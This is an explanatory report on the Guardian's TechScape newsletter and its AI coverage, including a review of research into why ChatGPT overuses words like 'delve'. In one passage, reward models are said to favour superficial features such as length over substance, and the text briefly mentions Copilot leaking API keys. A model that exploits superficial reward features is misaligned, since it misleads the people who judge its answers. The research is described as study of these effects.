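# The Guardian's TechScape newsletter and its coverage of AI

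## What is TechScape, and who writes it?

TechScape is a weekly email newsletter about technology from the Guardian, a British newspaper with American and Australian operations and a free website. Alex Hern, then the paper's UK technology editor, wrote it when it launched in July 2021. Blake Montgomery, the paper's US technology editor, later took over.

The evidence used here comes from outside TechScape: trade-press reports on the launch and on the two writers' careers, interviews with the Guardian's head of newsletters, and research by people who study the news or the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. It does not include the newsletter's archive. It is enough to establish who wrote TechScape and roughly when, but it is a poorer guide to what a typical issue was like.

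### A newsletter with a named writer

TechScape is a newsletter that one journalist writes under their own name, and the email is itself the article. Many other newspaper emails are little more than a list of headlines with links, which software or an editor puts together to bring readers to the website.

Toby Moses, who became the Guardian's first head of newsletters in 2021, explained its approach to newsletters to Kersley (2022), in *Why The Guardian is betting big on newsletters and ignoring click-throughs*. The Guardian had judged its newsletters largely by click-through, or how often readers followed a link from the email to the website, and Moses had tried to give that measure less weight. He pointed out that nobody judges a printed newspaper by how many of its readers visit the website. He also wanted to replace automated summaries with newsletters that had their own reporting and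 analysis. Byrne's *Newsletters*, an interview with Moses for a trade magazine in the same year, used TechScape as an example of the more personal voice that the format allows. Replies to nearly all the single-author emails go directly to the writer. Moses also thought newsletters should arrive on a regular schedule, because emails that arrive at random are too much like the social media feeds that readers want to escape.

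A weekly newsletter is due whether or not anything has happened, so its writer has to choose a subject and find something to say about it. The result can mix reported fact, explanation and personal judgement in the same few paragraphs, whereas a news reporter starts from an event, establishes what happened, attributes disputed claims to the people who make them and, by convention, keeps their own opinion out. Readers need to take some care with this mix when the subject is AI, because the reason a system behaves as it does is often unknown, and a writer's inference about it can appear right next to a fact the writer has checked. In his issue on "AI English", for example, Hern offered a reason for ChatGPT's heavy use of the word "delve".

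Newsletter readers in the United States are used to this mixture. *Email Newsletters as a Source of News* (Lipka, Matsa and Tomasik, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,153 American adults from August 2025. Among those who get any news from newsletters, about seven in ten at least sometimes read newsletters with briefings or summaries, six in ten read ones with deep dives into a particular issue, and 57% read ones with opinions. These figures cover all newsletters, including the many that don't come from news organisations.

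TechScape has a newspaper's staff behind it, which Moses emphasised when Byrne asked about Substack, the platform on which many journalists now publish for themselves. He said that writers there lack the editors, sub-editors and designers that a newspaper supplies, and that the Guardian's editors decide what its newsletters carry. Moses was promoting his own product, but the staffing figures partly support him. Byrne put his core team at six, and Newsworks, the marketing body for Britain's national newspapers, reported the appointment of a deputy editor to oversee the content of all the Guardian's newsletters. TechScape is therefore written in its writer's own voice, but the Guardian shares responsibility for it and has its own business relations with AI companies.

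### The launch

Newsworks also announced TechScape itself, naming Hern as the author, Wednesday as the publication day and 13 July as the date of the first edition. Hern promised to write about anything that he and his readers found interesting, from "the ways AI is changing the world" to home networking equipment.

The notice gives no year for the 13 July launch and is carelessly written, misspelling Hern's name once and calling the newsletter a podcast in its last line. Other sources place the launch in 2021. InPublishing, the trade magazine that ran Byrne's interview, reported it on 15 July 2021, and in May 2022 Kersley listed TechScape among the newsletters that the Guardian had started over the past year. The advertised Wednesday slot fits 2022 better, because 13 July was a Tuesday in 2021. The first issue therefore came out on Tuesday 13 July 2021, a day earlier than advertised, unless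 Newsworks got the date slightly wrong.

Its subject was a controversial new AI tool that, according to Newsworks, showed a future of work that "could be a mask for intellectual property theft". The notice does not name the tool, but it was probably GitHub Copilot. GitHub, a Microsoft company whose site programmers use to store and share code, had released a preview of Copilot about two weeks earlier. *Copilot or Co-Conspirator?*, a commentary by Wortsman, a Canadian law student, discusses an account of Copilot by Hern that covers both work and copyright. The commentary does not mention TechScape, so the identification is an inference.

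Copilot works much like predictive text on a phone. As a programmer types, it suggests the next line or a whole function (a self-contained block of code that does one job). According to Wortsman, Hern described simple jobs that a programmer could now hand over to it, such as reading the hours and minutes off a computer's clock or sending a valid request for data to Twitter. Hern also said that Copilot had leaked working API keys (the passwords that let one program into another's databases) and that it was accused of violating copyright because GitHub had trained it on other people's code.

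Two analyses cast doubt on the copyright allegation against Copilot. Albert Ziegler, an engineer at GitHub, found that Copilot reproduced existing code word for word in only about 0.1% of its suggestions, and that most of what it copied was code that everybody copies. But GitHub was assessing its own product, and 0.1% of a very large number of suggestions may still be a lot of copying. Andres Guadamuz, a professor of intellectual property law, thought that the snippets were too short and too common for copyright to protect, and that the law in several countries increasingly allowed developers to train on protected material.

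Another objection concerned "copyleft" licences, which let anyone reuse code on condition that the new work carries the same licence. Copilot was a commercial product trained partly on code under the best known of these, the GNU General Public License. Guadamuz answered that the condition applies only where someone has copied enough to need permission. Wortsman was less comfortable with this. She thought that making money from other people's work without paying or asking them went against the spirit of copyright, whether or not it was legal, and she expected that the courts would have to settle the matter. If the Newsworks notice was about Copilot, its "could be" roughly matched what lawyers knew in 2021.

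### Alex Hern

Hern had been an economics reporter and had worked for the New Statesman, a British political weekly, before he joined the Guardian (Roush, 2024, *Guardian tech editor Hern is departing*). He spent 11 years at the paper, so he joined in about 2013, and he became UK technology editor in 2019. Newsworks mentions that before TechScape he did stunts, such as creating his own cryptocurrency and working from a virtual-reality office, and covered major stories such as WannaCry, a ransomware attack that locked computers around the world in 2017, and Cambridge Analytica, the political consultancy that exploited Facebook users' data. When he started TechScape, he was an experienced technology reporter but not yet an AI specialist, and he covered AI along with privacy, security and the ethics of digital businesses.

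His departure followed a bad financial year for the Guardian. Advertising and supporter revenue fell short of budget in 2023/24, and the company wanted to cut costs by 4% to 5%. In May 2024 it invited staff to apply for voluntary redundancy, which meant leaving in return for a payment. Maher (2024), in *Guardian voluntary redundancy round ends with some prominent departures*, named several journalists who had confirmed they were leaving, including the media editor, Jim Waterson, but Hern was not among them. Maher wrote only that the trade magazine Press Gazette "understands" Hern to have accepted the offer, a word British journalists use when they trust their information but have nobody on the record. On 3 September 2024 Roush reported that Hern was leaving and did not mention redundancy. Hern therefore certainly left, and he very likely took the redundancy payment.

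Hern then moved to The Economist, a British weekly, as its AI writer. His SXSW London speaker biography, *Alex Hern*, describes the job as covering the science and technology of artificial intelligence.

### Blake Montgomery and the handover

By the time Hern left, Montgomery had been at the Guardian for about a year. *Guardian hires Montgomery to be US tech editor* (Roush, 2023) announced his appointment on 26 September 2023. He had worked first at BuzzFeed, as a technology reporter and then on breaking news, and later at The Daily Beast, where he covered Silicon Valley before becoming a breaking news editor and reporter. He had also reported and edited for EdSurge, a San Francisco publication about technology in education. In February 2022 he joined the technology site Gizmodo as a deputy editor. *Gizmodo hires Montgomery as deputy editor* (Ahmed, 2022) reported that he was to edit technology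 news and manage a team of reporters.

It is harder to say when Montgomery took over TechScape, because the trade-press reports on the two men's moves do not mention the newsletter. He cannot have started before he joined the Guardian in the autumn of 2023, and Hern is unlikely to have continued after he left in 2024. The best guess is the summer or early autumn of 2024. The reports also do not show whether the format or publication day changed with the writer, so the Wednesday slot is confirmed only for the newsletter as Hern launched it.

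TechScape passed from Hern, a UK technology editor, to Montgomery, a US technology editor who had reported on Silicon Valley for several years. An authored newsletter depends heavily on its author, so the change matters to anyone judging TechScape as a whole. Whether Hern got an explanation right is not much evidence about the issues Montgomery writes, and a study of the Guardian's technology coverage in general may not describe either man's newsletter very well.

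### How many people read it?

The Guardian's published subscriber totals combine all its newsletters, and the trade press gives no separate figure for TechScape. In May 2022 the Guardian claimed more than a million unique subscribers across some 50 newsletters. By March 2026 it reported more than five million across almost 60, according to *Guardian's first Substack experiment is republishing food newsletter* (Tobitt, 2026).

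The average Guardian newsletter must have more than 83,000 subscribers (five million divided by 60) if many people take several, because the Guardian counts each "unique" subscriber only once. Many people evidently did take several in 2022, when Moses told Byrne that a million or so people held several million subscriptions between them. But an average would show little about any one newsletter. Feast, the weekly food newsletter, has more than 100,000 subscribers, and nearly 70% of its emails get opened, but there is no particular reason to expect the same of a technology newsletter. Newsletters also differ in who reads them. The Guardian's own research found that Pushing Buttons, its gaming newsletter, has younger readers on average than many of its other products.

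Even a subscriber count for TechScape would not show how many people read it. Moses told Byrne that it is difficult to see what someone does with an email after opening it, and that he learned more from readers' replies. In the American survey by Lipka and colleagues, 62% of people who get news from newsletters said they do not read most of those they receive.

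## Did its explanation of why ChatGPT says "delve" hold up?

The explanation has partly held up. In the TechScape issue of 16 April 2024, Alex Hern suggested that ChatGPT overused "delve" because low-paid workers in African countries, where the word is more common, had helped to train it. Later experiments moderately support the idea that such workers' judgements affect a model's vocabulary. Nobody has shown that "delve" came from their variety of English, and there is little evidence for or against it.

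### What Hern proposed

The TechScape issue came after an argument on X. The investor and essayist Paul Graham had taken the word "delve" in an unsolicited email about a project as a sign that ChatGPT had written the email. He also argued, according to the Nigerian news site TheCable, that people use certain words only in writing, when they want to sound clever. Nigerians who used such words objected.

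The programmer Simon Willison summarised Hern's explanation on his blog. According to Willison, in *How cheap, outsourced labour in Africa is shaping AI English*, "delve" was appearing 10 to 100 times more than a few years earlier in articles on PubMed, a database of medical research. Companies like OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, often send training work to countries such as Nigeria, where people have excellent English and wages are low. The workers compare a model's answers and vote for the best. Formal Nigerian writing has a slightly different vocabulary from British or American writing, so they may have been teaching the model to favour Nigerian English. Willison thought this "a pretty solid theory".

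Willison wrote that Hern "theorizes" this, which suggests that the issue presented it as conjecture. But the issue's headline, which Willison reused for his post, stated as fact that African labour "is shaping AI English".

The theory claims that workers' choices between answers change which words a model uses, and that the words they favour come from their own regional English. The first claim could be true without the second. A worker in Lagos might choose an answer containing "delve" because the word is ordinary in Nigerian business prose. But a worker in either Lagos or Ohio might choose it because the word looks learned to someone skimming an unfamiliar text.

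### How feedback could change a model's vocabulary

A large language model is an AI system that produces text. Its developer first trains it to predict the next word in an enormous collection of writing. The result, called a base model, can continue a passage but often makes a poor assistant. The developer then trains it on sample conversations in which an assistant responds well, a stage called supervised fine-tuning.

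Learning from human feedback usually comes next. The model produces two or more answers to the same request, and an annotator (a person paid to compare, rate or write answers) picks the one they prefer. The developer then uses many such choices to make the model more likely to produce the kind of answer annotators prefer. In the best-known version, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer typically trains a second model, called a reward model, to predict the annotators' choices. The reward model scores large numbers of new answers that no person reads, and the developer trains the chatbot to score highly. A newer method, direct preference optimisation, trains the chatbot directly on the annotators' choices, without a reward model.

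Training can make a chatbot use "delve" more without anyone asking annotators about the word, because they judge whole answers. If answers containing "intricate" win slightly more often than answers without it, training can make "intricate" more likely, along with anything else the winning answers have in common. The reward model can also exaggerate a pattern or get it wrong. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) studied how such models rely on superficial features of an answer, such as its length. On average, these features correlated at +0.36 with the trained models' preferences and at −0.12 with people's. A chatbot can therefore pick up a habit that its annotators did not much like.

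Annotators may also write some of the sample conversations used for supervised fine-tuning, so their English could enter a model without any voting.

### The first tests

In *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, Juzek and Ward (2024) cited Hern's issue and tested his idea alongside several others. They studied lexical overuse, in which a model uses certain words far more often than human writers do.

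They began with 26.7 million PubMed abstracts and looked for words that had become much more common between 2020 and 2024. They set aside those with an obvious cause, such as "omicron", and stopped when they had 50 unexplained ones. They then had ChatGPT-3.5 summarise 10,000 abstracts from 2020 and write new abstracts from the summaries, and compared its vocabulary with that of the originals. ChatGPT overused 21 of the 50 words. These "focal words" included "intricate", "underscores", "realm" and four forms of "delve". Use of "delve" in PubMed had risen about 15-fold and of "delves" about 68-fold, which fits the range Willison gave.

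ChatGPT's overuse of words like "delve" did not seem to come from the text used for next-word training. ChatGPT used "delves" 183 times per million words in the abstracts it wrote, while Juzek and Ward found it less than once per million in both Wikipedia and a large collection of news and transcripts. OpenAI does not publish its training data, so Juzek and Ward could only check sources that it probably includes.

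To check the dialect claim, they used the International Corpus of English, which has collections of text from many countries. They found no evidence that the focal words were especially common in any one variety of English, and concluded that this first look did not support Hern's hypothesis. The test was weak, however, because most of the national collections hold only about a million words. "Delve" appears roughly twice per million words in the news collection. At that rate, a national collection might contain one, two or four examples by luck, so it would be hard to spot a country that used the word twice as often as its neighbours. The result is evidence against a very large difference between countries, but little evidence about a modest one.

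Juzek and Ward then tried to find which stage of training introduced the words. They could not examine ChatGPT's internals, so they used Llama 2, which Meta had released in both a base version and a chat version trained further with supervised fine-tuning and RLHF. They gave both versions the human-written abstracts and ChatGPT's rewrites, and measured per-word entropy, which is roughly how uncertain a model is about the words in a text. Lower entropy means the text is closer to what the model would predict.

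| | Human-written abstracts | ChatGPT-written abstracts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 base | 1.616 | 1.633 |
| Llama 2 chat | 1.051 | 0.886 |

Entropy fell further from the base version to the chat version for ChatGPT's abstracts (by 0.747, from 1.633 to 0.886) than for the human ones (by 0.565). This extra fall is the relevant evidence, because the chat version's predictions were more certain for all text. The two kinds of text were about equally predictable for the base version, but ChatGPT's was clearly easier for the chat version to predict. Both versions have the same basic design, so something in the later training must have moved Llama 2 towards the way ChatGPT writes. Llama 3 and 3.1 showed the same pattern, though the extra fall was less than half as large.

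This comparison cannot separate the effects of RLHF from those of supervised fine-tuning, because the chat version had both. It also cannot isolate vocabulary, since ChatGPT's abstracts may differ from human ones in sentence structure and other ways. It does narrow the possible cause to the later stages of training, where annotators work.

Juzek and Ward also recruited 201 participants in India to choose the better abstract from pairs in which one had focal words and the other didn't. The 607 ratings left after exclusions showed a slight preference for the abstracts without focal words, small enough to be chance. Where "delve" appeared in the opening sentence, participants preferred the other version by a statistically significant margin. By then "delve" was notorious, and the researchers suspected that some participants had recognised it as a mark of AI writing. They had also told ChatGPT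 to include particular words, which can make an abstract worse for other reasons. The experiment therefore didn't support the feedback claim, but it was too flawed to be strong evidence against it.

### An experiment with mostly African raters

*Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (Juzek and Ward, 2025), their second attempt, dealt with several of these problems. They found the suspect words by comparing the base version of Llama 3.2 with its "Instruct" version, which had been through feedback training. They gave both models the first halves of 9,853 abstracts and asked each to continue the text. "Nuanced" appeared 0.6 times per million words in the base version's continuations and 51.4 times in the Instruct version's. The Instruct version used 814 words significantly more than the base version did, and it used 813 of those significantly more than the human authors had.

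The researchers scored each word by its percentage increase between the two versions, and scored each text by adding up its words' scores. They had the Instruct version write 500 variants of each of 50 abstracts. From these they chose 30 pairs of texts of similar length, one rich in suspect words and the other not, so they didn't have to insert any words themselves. They also discarded any text containing one of the original 21 focal words, to avoid another backlash, so they did not test "delve" itself in this experiment.

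They recruited 400 people, about 90% of them from Africa and the rest from Southeast Asia, in countries where English is an official or widely used language. Many failed attention checks or answered impossibly fast. In the 4,039 ratings that remained, participants preferred the texts rich in suspect words by 52.4% to 47.6%.

This supports the feedback claim by supplying evidence it had lacked. In a similar task, people from regions where AI companies often recruit annotators slightly preferred the kind of vocabulary that the trained model overuses. A preference this small would not be noticeable in any one person's answers, but a developer collects many comparisons, and training can turn a slight, consistent preference into a strong tendency.

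The statistics are less decisive than they look. Juzek and Ward's main test put the odds of such a result arising by chance below 1 in 100, but it treated all 4,039 ratings as independent, even though each participant rated up to 20 pairs and everyone saw texts from the same 30 pairs. A second analysis allowed for this, but its published figures imply a margin of error of about three percentage points either way, which would include an even split. The researchers reported that analysis as highly significant, but the figure they gave compares the preference with zero instead of 50%. Results also differed between pairs, with participants choosing the word-rich text 54.5% of the time when it did not contain "nuanced" and 46.6% of the time when it did, perhaps because that word had become suspicious too.

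It is also uncertain which part of the later training matters most. Juzek and Ward attributed the difference between the two Llama versions mainly to feedback and thought that supervised fine-tuning was not known to cause overuse. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) gives a reason to question this. Parikh asked 105 models to name a tree, a tool, a flower and so on in one word, and found that they largely gave the same answers, with "oak" making up 95% of the trees. In three training pipelines with public intermediate versions, supervised fine-tuning produced the largest shift towards these shared answers, and later stages changed little. Naming a tree is a different task from writing an abstract, so the finding does not overturn the feedback claim, but it makes it more likely that some of the overuse comes from the sample conversations used in supervised fine-tuning, before the feedback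 stage.

### Is it Nigerian English?

The 2025 experiment had African participants, but it could not test the dialect claim because it had no comparison group. Regional English would have been a plausible reason for the preference if Americans had rated the same pairs and not shared it, but not if they had shown it too. Juzek and Ward listed age, location, dialect and the task itself as explanations they could not separate. The preference might be generational, since the participants were 30 years old on average and almost all of the overused words were already becoming more common before ChatGPT. It might also come from hurried annotators treating certain words as a quick sign of quality.

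Chooi (2026), in *Stylistic Transfer from Annotator Communities to Large Language Models*, tested the explanation more directly. In March 2024, Remotasks, an annotation platform owned by the American company Scale AI, cut off its workers in Nigeria. Meta had released Llama 2 eight months earlier and released Llama 3.1 four months later. If Nigerians had helped to train only the older model, only that model should show their influence. That premise is an informed guess, because Chooi thought it highly likely that Meta had used Scale AI but had no record of who annotated either model.

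Chooi had the base and chat versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 answer the same sets of questions, counted every pair of adjacent words, and compared the counts with collections of Nigerian and American English. Distance was measured from 0 for identical patterns to 1 for patterns with nothing in common. Both base models were 0.0149 closer to the Nigerian collection than to the American one. In the chat versions, this gap grew to 0.0182 for Llama 2 and shrank to 0.0133 for Llama 3.1. Llama 2's chat version also tended to write "it is" where Llama 3.1's wrote "it's", which Chooi connects with the emphasis on formal English in Nigerian schools.

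The changes are in the direction Hern's theory would predict, but they are tiny, and Llama 2 moved towards Nigerian English only in a relative sense. Its chat version was further from both collections than its base version, but the distance from the Nigerian one grew less. The base models were also closer to Nigerian English, which is odd because Chooi describes the internet text used for that stage as mostly American. The most likely reason is that the two collections contain different kinds of writing, a problem Chooi acknowledges. A model that became more formal for any reason might then appear to become more Nigerian. Meta may also have changed its sample conversations between the two releases.

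Chooi's counts for "delve" itself are too small to be conclusive. The word appeared in 5 of about 400,000 word pairs in the Nigerian collection and 22 of about 7 million in the American one, a rate roughly four times as high. This is the best evidence so far that Nigerians do use the word more, but one use can fall into two pairs, so the five may represent only three uses. The results from the models, if anything, weigh against the explanation. Llama 3.1's chat version, which probably had no Nigerian annotators, produced 12 such pairs, compared with 7 in a slightly smaller sample from Llama 2's chat version.

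ChatGPT's word choices also changed quickly. When Juzek and Ward repeated their 2024 test with GPT-4o-mini, a later OpenAI model, "delves" had dropped from 183 uses per million words to 23, while "underscores" had risen from 60 to 1,049. OpenAI may have intervened, or annotators may have begun to mark "delve" down. Either way, a theory based on the use of "delve" in Nigerian English does not explain why "underscores" became so common.

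The overuse also occurs in other languages. Juzek (2026), in *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages*, had another OpenAI model finish news sentences and compared its endings with the real ones. In 24 of the 34 languages, the model overused verbs meaning "emphasise", "stress" or "highlight". Nigerian usage cannot directly account for the Finnish or Turkish words, although Juzek suggests that preferences learned mostly in English might carry over to words with similar meanings in other languages. The pattern fits at least as well with annotators rewarding an important-sounding style. *Isolating LLM Lexical Bias* (Ming, Hernandez and Juzek, 2026) examined a version of this idea, that feedback pushes models towards a "language of prestige", in six model families.

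The dialect claim may be getting harder to test, because people no longer do all of the rating. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of another verbal habit of language models, uses four public sets of rated answer pairs that developers have used to train open models. OpenAI's models had judged about 331,000 of the pairs and people about 29,000. A model trained on the machine-judged pairs could pick up a regional preference only indirectly, through what the judging model had learned from its own annotators. Chooi proposes a cleaner experiment, which would start with identical base models, give them the same sample conversations, and then have annotators from different English-speaking countries rate their answers.

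## How does it treat OpenAI, AI safety, hype and industry power?

There is too little independent evidence to say how TechScape treats these subjects. Outside writers appear to have described only two issues in any detail, both by Alex Hern, and nobody seems to have published a study of the newsletter's line on AI. Researchers have looked more often at the Guardian's AI coverage as a whole, usually alongside that of other papers. The Guardian has had a commercial agreement with OpenAI since February 2025. Neither that research nor the agreement shows what Hern or Blake Montgomery wrote in the newsletter.

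### The two issues that outsiders describe

Hern's issue on "AI English" was mainly about vocabulary, but the low-paid annotation work that Willison mentions was central to its explanation. The headline put "cheap, outsourced labour" first. The launch issue raised the question of intellectual property theft.

Both issues were about the terms on which AI companies get code or labour from other people. They suggest that Hern was willing to write critically about the industry, but they are not a fair sample of the roughly 150 issues he wrote over about three years. One description comes from a notice promoting the launch, and the other from a programmer interested in why ChatGPT writes as it does. Both writers would have had less reason to mention an issue that repeated a company's claims without question.

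No outside account describes what Hern argued about AI safety, the effort to stop AI systems from causing serious harm. Montgomery has probably written more than 100 issues, but no outside account covers any of his issues on these subjects. The newsletter itself is therefore the only source for what TechScape has said about OpenAI since 2024.

### The Guardian's coverage of AI risks

The Guardian's news pages are better documented. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) compared how news sites in six countries covered the risks of AI between January 2022 and October 2024. The researchers searched a global news database for 40 terms, such as "chatbot", "deepfake" and "facial recognition", and downloaded 31,252 articles. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, picked out the articles that described an effect of AI and summarised any harmful effects. It sorted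 each harm into one of seven categories from the MIT AI Risk Repository, which combines 56 earlier lists of AI risks. When the researchers checked samples by hand, they found that the model had captured the harms properly in 48 of 50 articles and that its sorting of 300 harms closely matched their own.

In all, 12,385 articles reported at least one harm. Of the 2,114 from British sites, 803 came from theguardian.com, nearly three times as many as from the second-place Telegraph. This does not show that the Guardian was unusually worried about AI, because its website is free and the researchers could download only 17.5% of the articles they wanted. The rest had disappeared or were behind a paywall or sign-up page.

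The table shows how many of these articles reported each kind of harm. One article can count in several rows.

| Kind of risk | What it includes | UK | US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | Disinformation campaigns, surveillance, cyberattacks, fraud | 38.0% | 31.1% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | Job losses, concentration of power, weak regulation, energy use | 36.8% | 37.4% |
| Discrimination and toxicity | Unfair treatment of groups, abusive content | 21.2% | 20.2% |
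| System safety, failures and limitations | AI pursuing its own goals, dangerous capabilities, unreliable or opaque systems | 18.9% | 20.1% |
| Misinformation | False information that a system produces by accident | 18.4% | 19.5% |
| Privacy and security | Leaks of personal data, attacks on AI systems | 15.4% | 14.4% |
| Human-computer interaction | Over-reliance, loss of human control over decisions | 10.9% | 9.2% |

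British sites reported malicious use more often than American ones, and coverage in the two countries was otherwise similar. But the categories don't match the questions people usually ask about AI coverage. "System safety" includes both the fear that an AI system might turn against its makers and the everyday problem of software making mistakes. The power of a few large companies and the race between AI developers share a category with job losses and data centres' electricity use.

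The study also gives no breakdown for individual newspapers, and the national figures are a poor substitute even though the Guardian supplied 38% of the British articles. Socioeconomic harm appears in 36.8% of the British articles, but that figure would be about the same if the rate were 45% in the Guardian and 32% elsewhere, or 28% in the Guardian and 42% elsewhere. Because the sample contains only articles that report some harm, it also can't show how often the Guardian presents AI as good news.

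Allaham and colleagues also looked at political leaning, but only in American outlets. Those rated as right-wing reported socioeconomic harm least often (25.7% of their articles, against 36.7% for left-wing outlets) and discrimination most often (36.1% against 24.9%), though many of their discrimination stories were about bias against conservatives. On system safety, left-wing outlets tended to write about systems that work badly, such as ChatGPT with its easily broken safeguards, while right-wing outlets focused on AI that might escape control or destroy humanity.

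British evidence for placing the Guardian, a left-of-centre paper, on the American scale is thin and inconsistent. Allaham and colleagues cite 2018 work by J. Scott Brennen, which found that left-leaning British outlets emphasised discrimination, algorithmic bias and privacy, while right-leaning ones emphasised economics and national security. They also cite Roe and Perkins, who found no strong polarisation in British headlines about ChatGPT and AI in 2023.

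### A high score for "AI anxiety"

*An Alien in the Newsroom* (Sanguinetti and Palomo, 2024) gives separate figures for the Guardian. It covers 1,682 headlines about AI from ten newspapers in five countries, published between June 2022 and May 2023, six months either side of ChatGPT's launch. The researchers wanted to measure "AI anxiety", their term for the unease that comes from presenting AI as an alien force that acts by itself and that nobody understands or controls. They contrasted this with coverage that treats AI as something people build and are responsible for.

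They scored each headline on nine features and combined the results into an index. A headline scored higher if AI was the subject of the sentence and did something human, if it referred to the future or to uncertainty, or if it mentioned a threat such as AI replacing people. It scored lower if it named particular people, places or organisations.

The Guardian had the second-highest score of the ten papers over the whole year, behind the Manchester Evening News and ahead of the New York Times. Its score fell by 6.23% after ChatGPT appeared, while the number of AI headlines it published rose almost fivefold, from 54 to about 266. The combined score of the five national papers fell by 6.82%, while that of the five regional papers rose by 61.41%. Sanguinetti and Palomo suggested that papers with little experience of AI had rushed to cover it. They took the high scores of the top three papers,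 all in English, as a sign of more sensational and hyped coverage.

That reading is doubtful for the Guardian, because several of the nine features have little to do with hype. A headline scores higher if it is easy to read or addresses the reader as "you". The question about threats also covered AI that people can use to discriminate, deceive or steal, so an accurate headline about a biased hiring system would raise a paper's score. The researchers attributed part of the Guardian's result to critical opinion pieces by well-known writers and to its international readership, which leads to fewer headlines about specific places and people. The nine features were also only loosely related to one another, with a reliability score of 0.587, while researchers usually look for at least 0.7. With only 54 Guardian headlines from before ChatGPT, a fall of 6% could easily be chance.

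The result is also old, since the last headlines date from May 2023, a few months before Montgomery joined the paper. The headlines cover everything the Guardian published online about AI, so any from TechScape would be a small part of the total.

Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024), in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, studied almost the same twelve months using whole articles. They collected 5,846 articles from 18 of the most visited free English-language news sites, including the Guardian, and used software to label AI's role in each sentence that mentioned it. In a sentence about a warning, for example, artists might be labelled as the people giving it and AI images as its subject. After ChatGPT's launch, coverage rose tenfold, AI became more closely associated with danger, and experts and political leaders featured more prominently. Because these results combine the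 Guardian with sites as different as Fox News, the Daily Mail and People magazine, they are little help in comparing it with its rivals. But they make it likely that a Guardian reader in 2023 saw AI linked with danger more often than a year earlier.

### Hype in the wider press

Coverage that discusses the dangers of AI more is not necessarily more critical of AI companies. A company can benefit if people believe its product is powerful enough to be frightening, and a newspaper can print alarming predictions while still getting most of its information from the industry.

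Rasmus Nielsen, then director of the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism at Oxford, thought deference to the industry was the larger problem. His *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* (2024) responded to a common complaint among technologists that journalists are obsessed with killer robots. Nielsen accepted that such stories exist, but argued that most coverage follows the industry and often takes its claims at face value. Brennen's 2018 study at the same institute had found that nearly 60% of British articles about AI centred on industry products, initiatives or announcements. A third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities. Nielsen also cited a review of 30 studies from various countries, most of which found that coverage was largely positive and treated AI as an economic story.

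Nielsen acknowledged that most of this research predates the boom in generative AI. He also said that some individual journalists and outlets are highly respected for their AI reporting. An average across the British press can't show whether Hern, the specialist who wrote the newsletter, was one of these exceptions.

Later research found a more cautious press. João Magalhães and Rik Smit examined AI coverage in the New York Times, the Dutch paper De Volkskrant and the Brazilian paper Folha de S.Paulo from June 2020 to September 2023. According to *Less hype, more drama*, the University of Manchester's summary of their article, they found fascination with ChatGPT but also considerable tension and doubt. The papers reported on struggles between governments, companies, experts and citizens, and compared AI with nuclear weapons and climate change. All three shared a belief that AI would change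 society whatever anyone did, even if nobody knew how.

Magalhães did not think this excused journalists. He argued that treating AI as inevitable served the big technology companies' interests, and that newspapers should have given more space to people who want to resist the way companies are introducing it. He conceded that companies can push AI into people's lives in ways that are hard to avoid. Journalists can accurately report that, but calling AI inevitable is wrong because it leaves out the laws, strikes, lawsuits and boycotts that could still change the outcome.

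The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Nielsen's British figures come from 2018, and the later study covers other countries and mostly later years, so the press may have become more sceptical in between. The two accounts also measure different things. A newspaper can doubt what a chatbot can do today and still assume that everyone will soon have to use one. What counts as hype also changes over time. Language models can now do far more than any AI system could in 2018, so some claims that went beyond the evidence then would not do so today.

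Neither account gives a result for TechScape, and the later study did not include the Guardian at all.

### The agreement with OpenAI

OpenAI (2025) announced a "strategic partnership" with Guardian Media Group, the newspaper's publisher, on 14 February. ChatGPT would show summaries of Guardian journalism, with credit and links to the original. The Guardian would introduce ChatGPT Enterprise, the version for large organisations, across its business and use it to develop new products and tools. The trade magazine Press Gazette reported that OpenAI would pay the Guardian to use its journalism, and that the agreement covered the archive as well as new reporting.

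Neither announcement covers how much OpenAI pays, for how long, or whether it may train its models on Guardian articles as well as show extracts in ChatGPT's answers. The announcements also differ slightly on what users will see, with OpenAI promising "extended summaries" and the Guardian describing short ones. The terms may have changed since.

The Guardian had reason to want an agreement. Press Gazette found that ChatGPT was already using the Guardian's journalism, sometimes without a link. When the magazine asked for a summary of the day's Guardian news, ChatGPT gave a 260-word answer with no link. The Financial Times, Axel Springer, Hearst and News Corp had signed similar agreements, while the New York Times, Mumsnet and The Intercept were suing OpenAI for training its models on their work without permission. The Guardian had just joined a legal action, filed on 13 February, that accused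 the Canadian company Cohere of using publishers' work without permission to develop and run its AI systems.

The agreement gives the Guardian a financial interest in OpenAI. A year earlier the paper had been cutting costs after its revenue fell short, so it probably welcomed a new source of income. It would also benefit from ChatGPT's popularity if the links bring in readers. An editor might therefore go easier on OpenAI without being asked, and readers of any Guardian article about the company have good reason to want the agreement disclosed.

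But the agreement isn't evidence that this has happened. Nothing in either announcement gives OpenAI a say in what Guardian journalists write, and newspapers have long reported critically on companies that advertise with them. Some of the Guardian's interests also favour criticism, because a publisher that sells licences benefits when readers and courts believe that AI companies should pay for what they use. If business did affect coverage, the most likely result might be that the Guardian would treat companies that pay gently and others harshly.

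Hern's issues, including the two that outsiders describe, came out before the agreement, so they can't show whether it changed anything. Comparing them with Montgomery's wouldn't show this either, because any difference might come from the change of writer. A fairer test would use only Montgomery's issues, since he probably wrote TechScape for about six months before the agreement. It would compare how he treated OpenAI before and after February 2025 with how he treated a rival that does not pay the Guardian.
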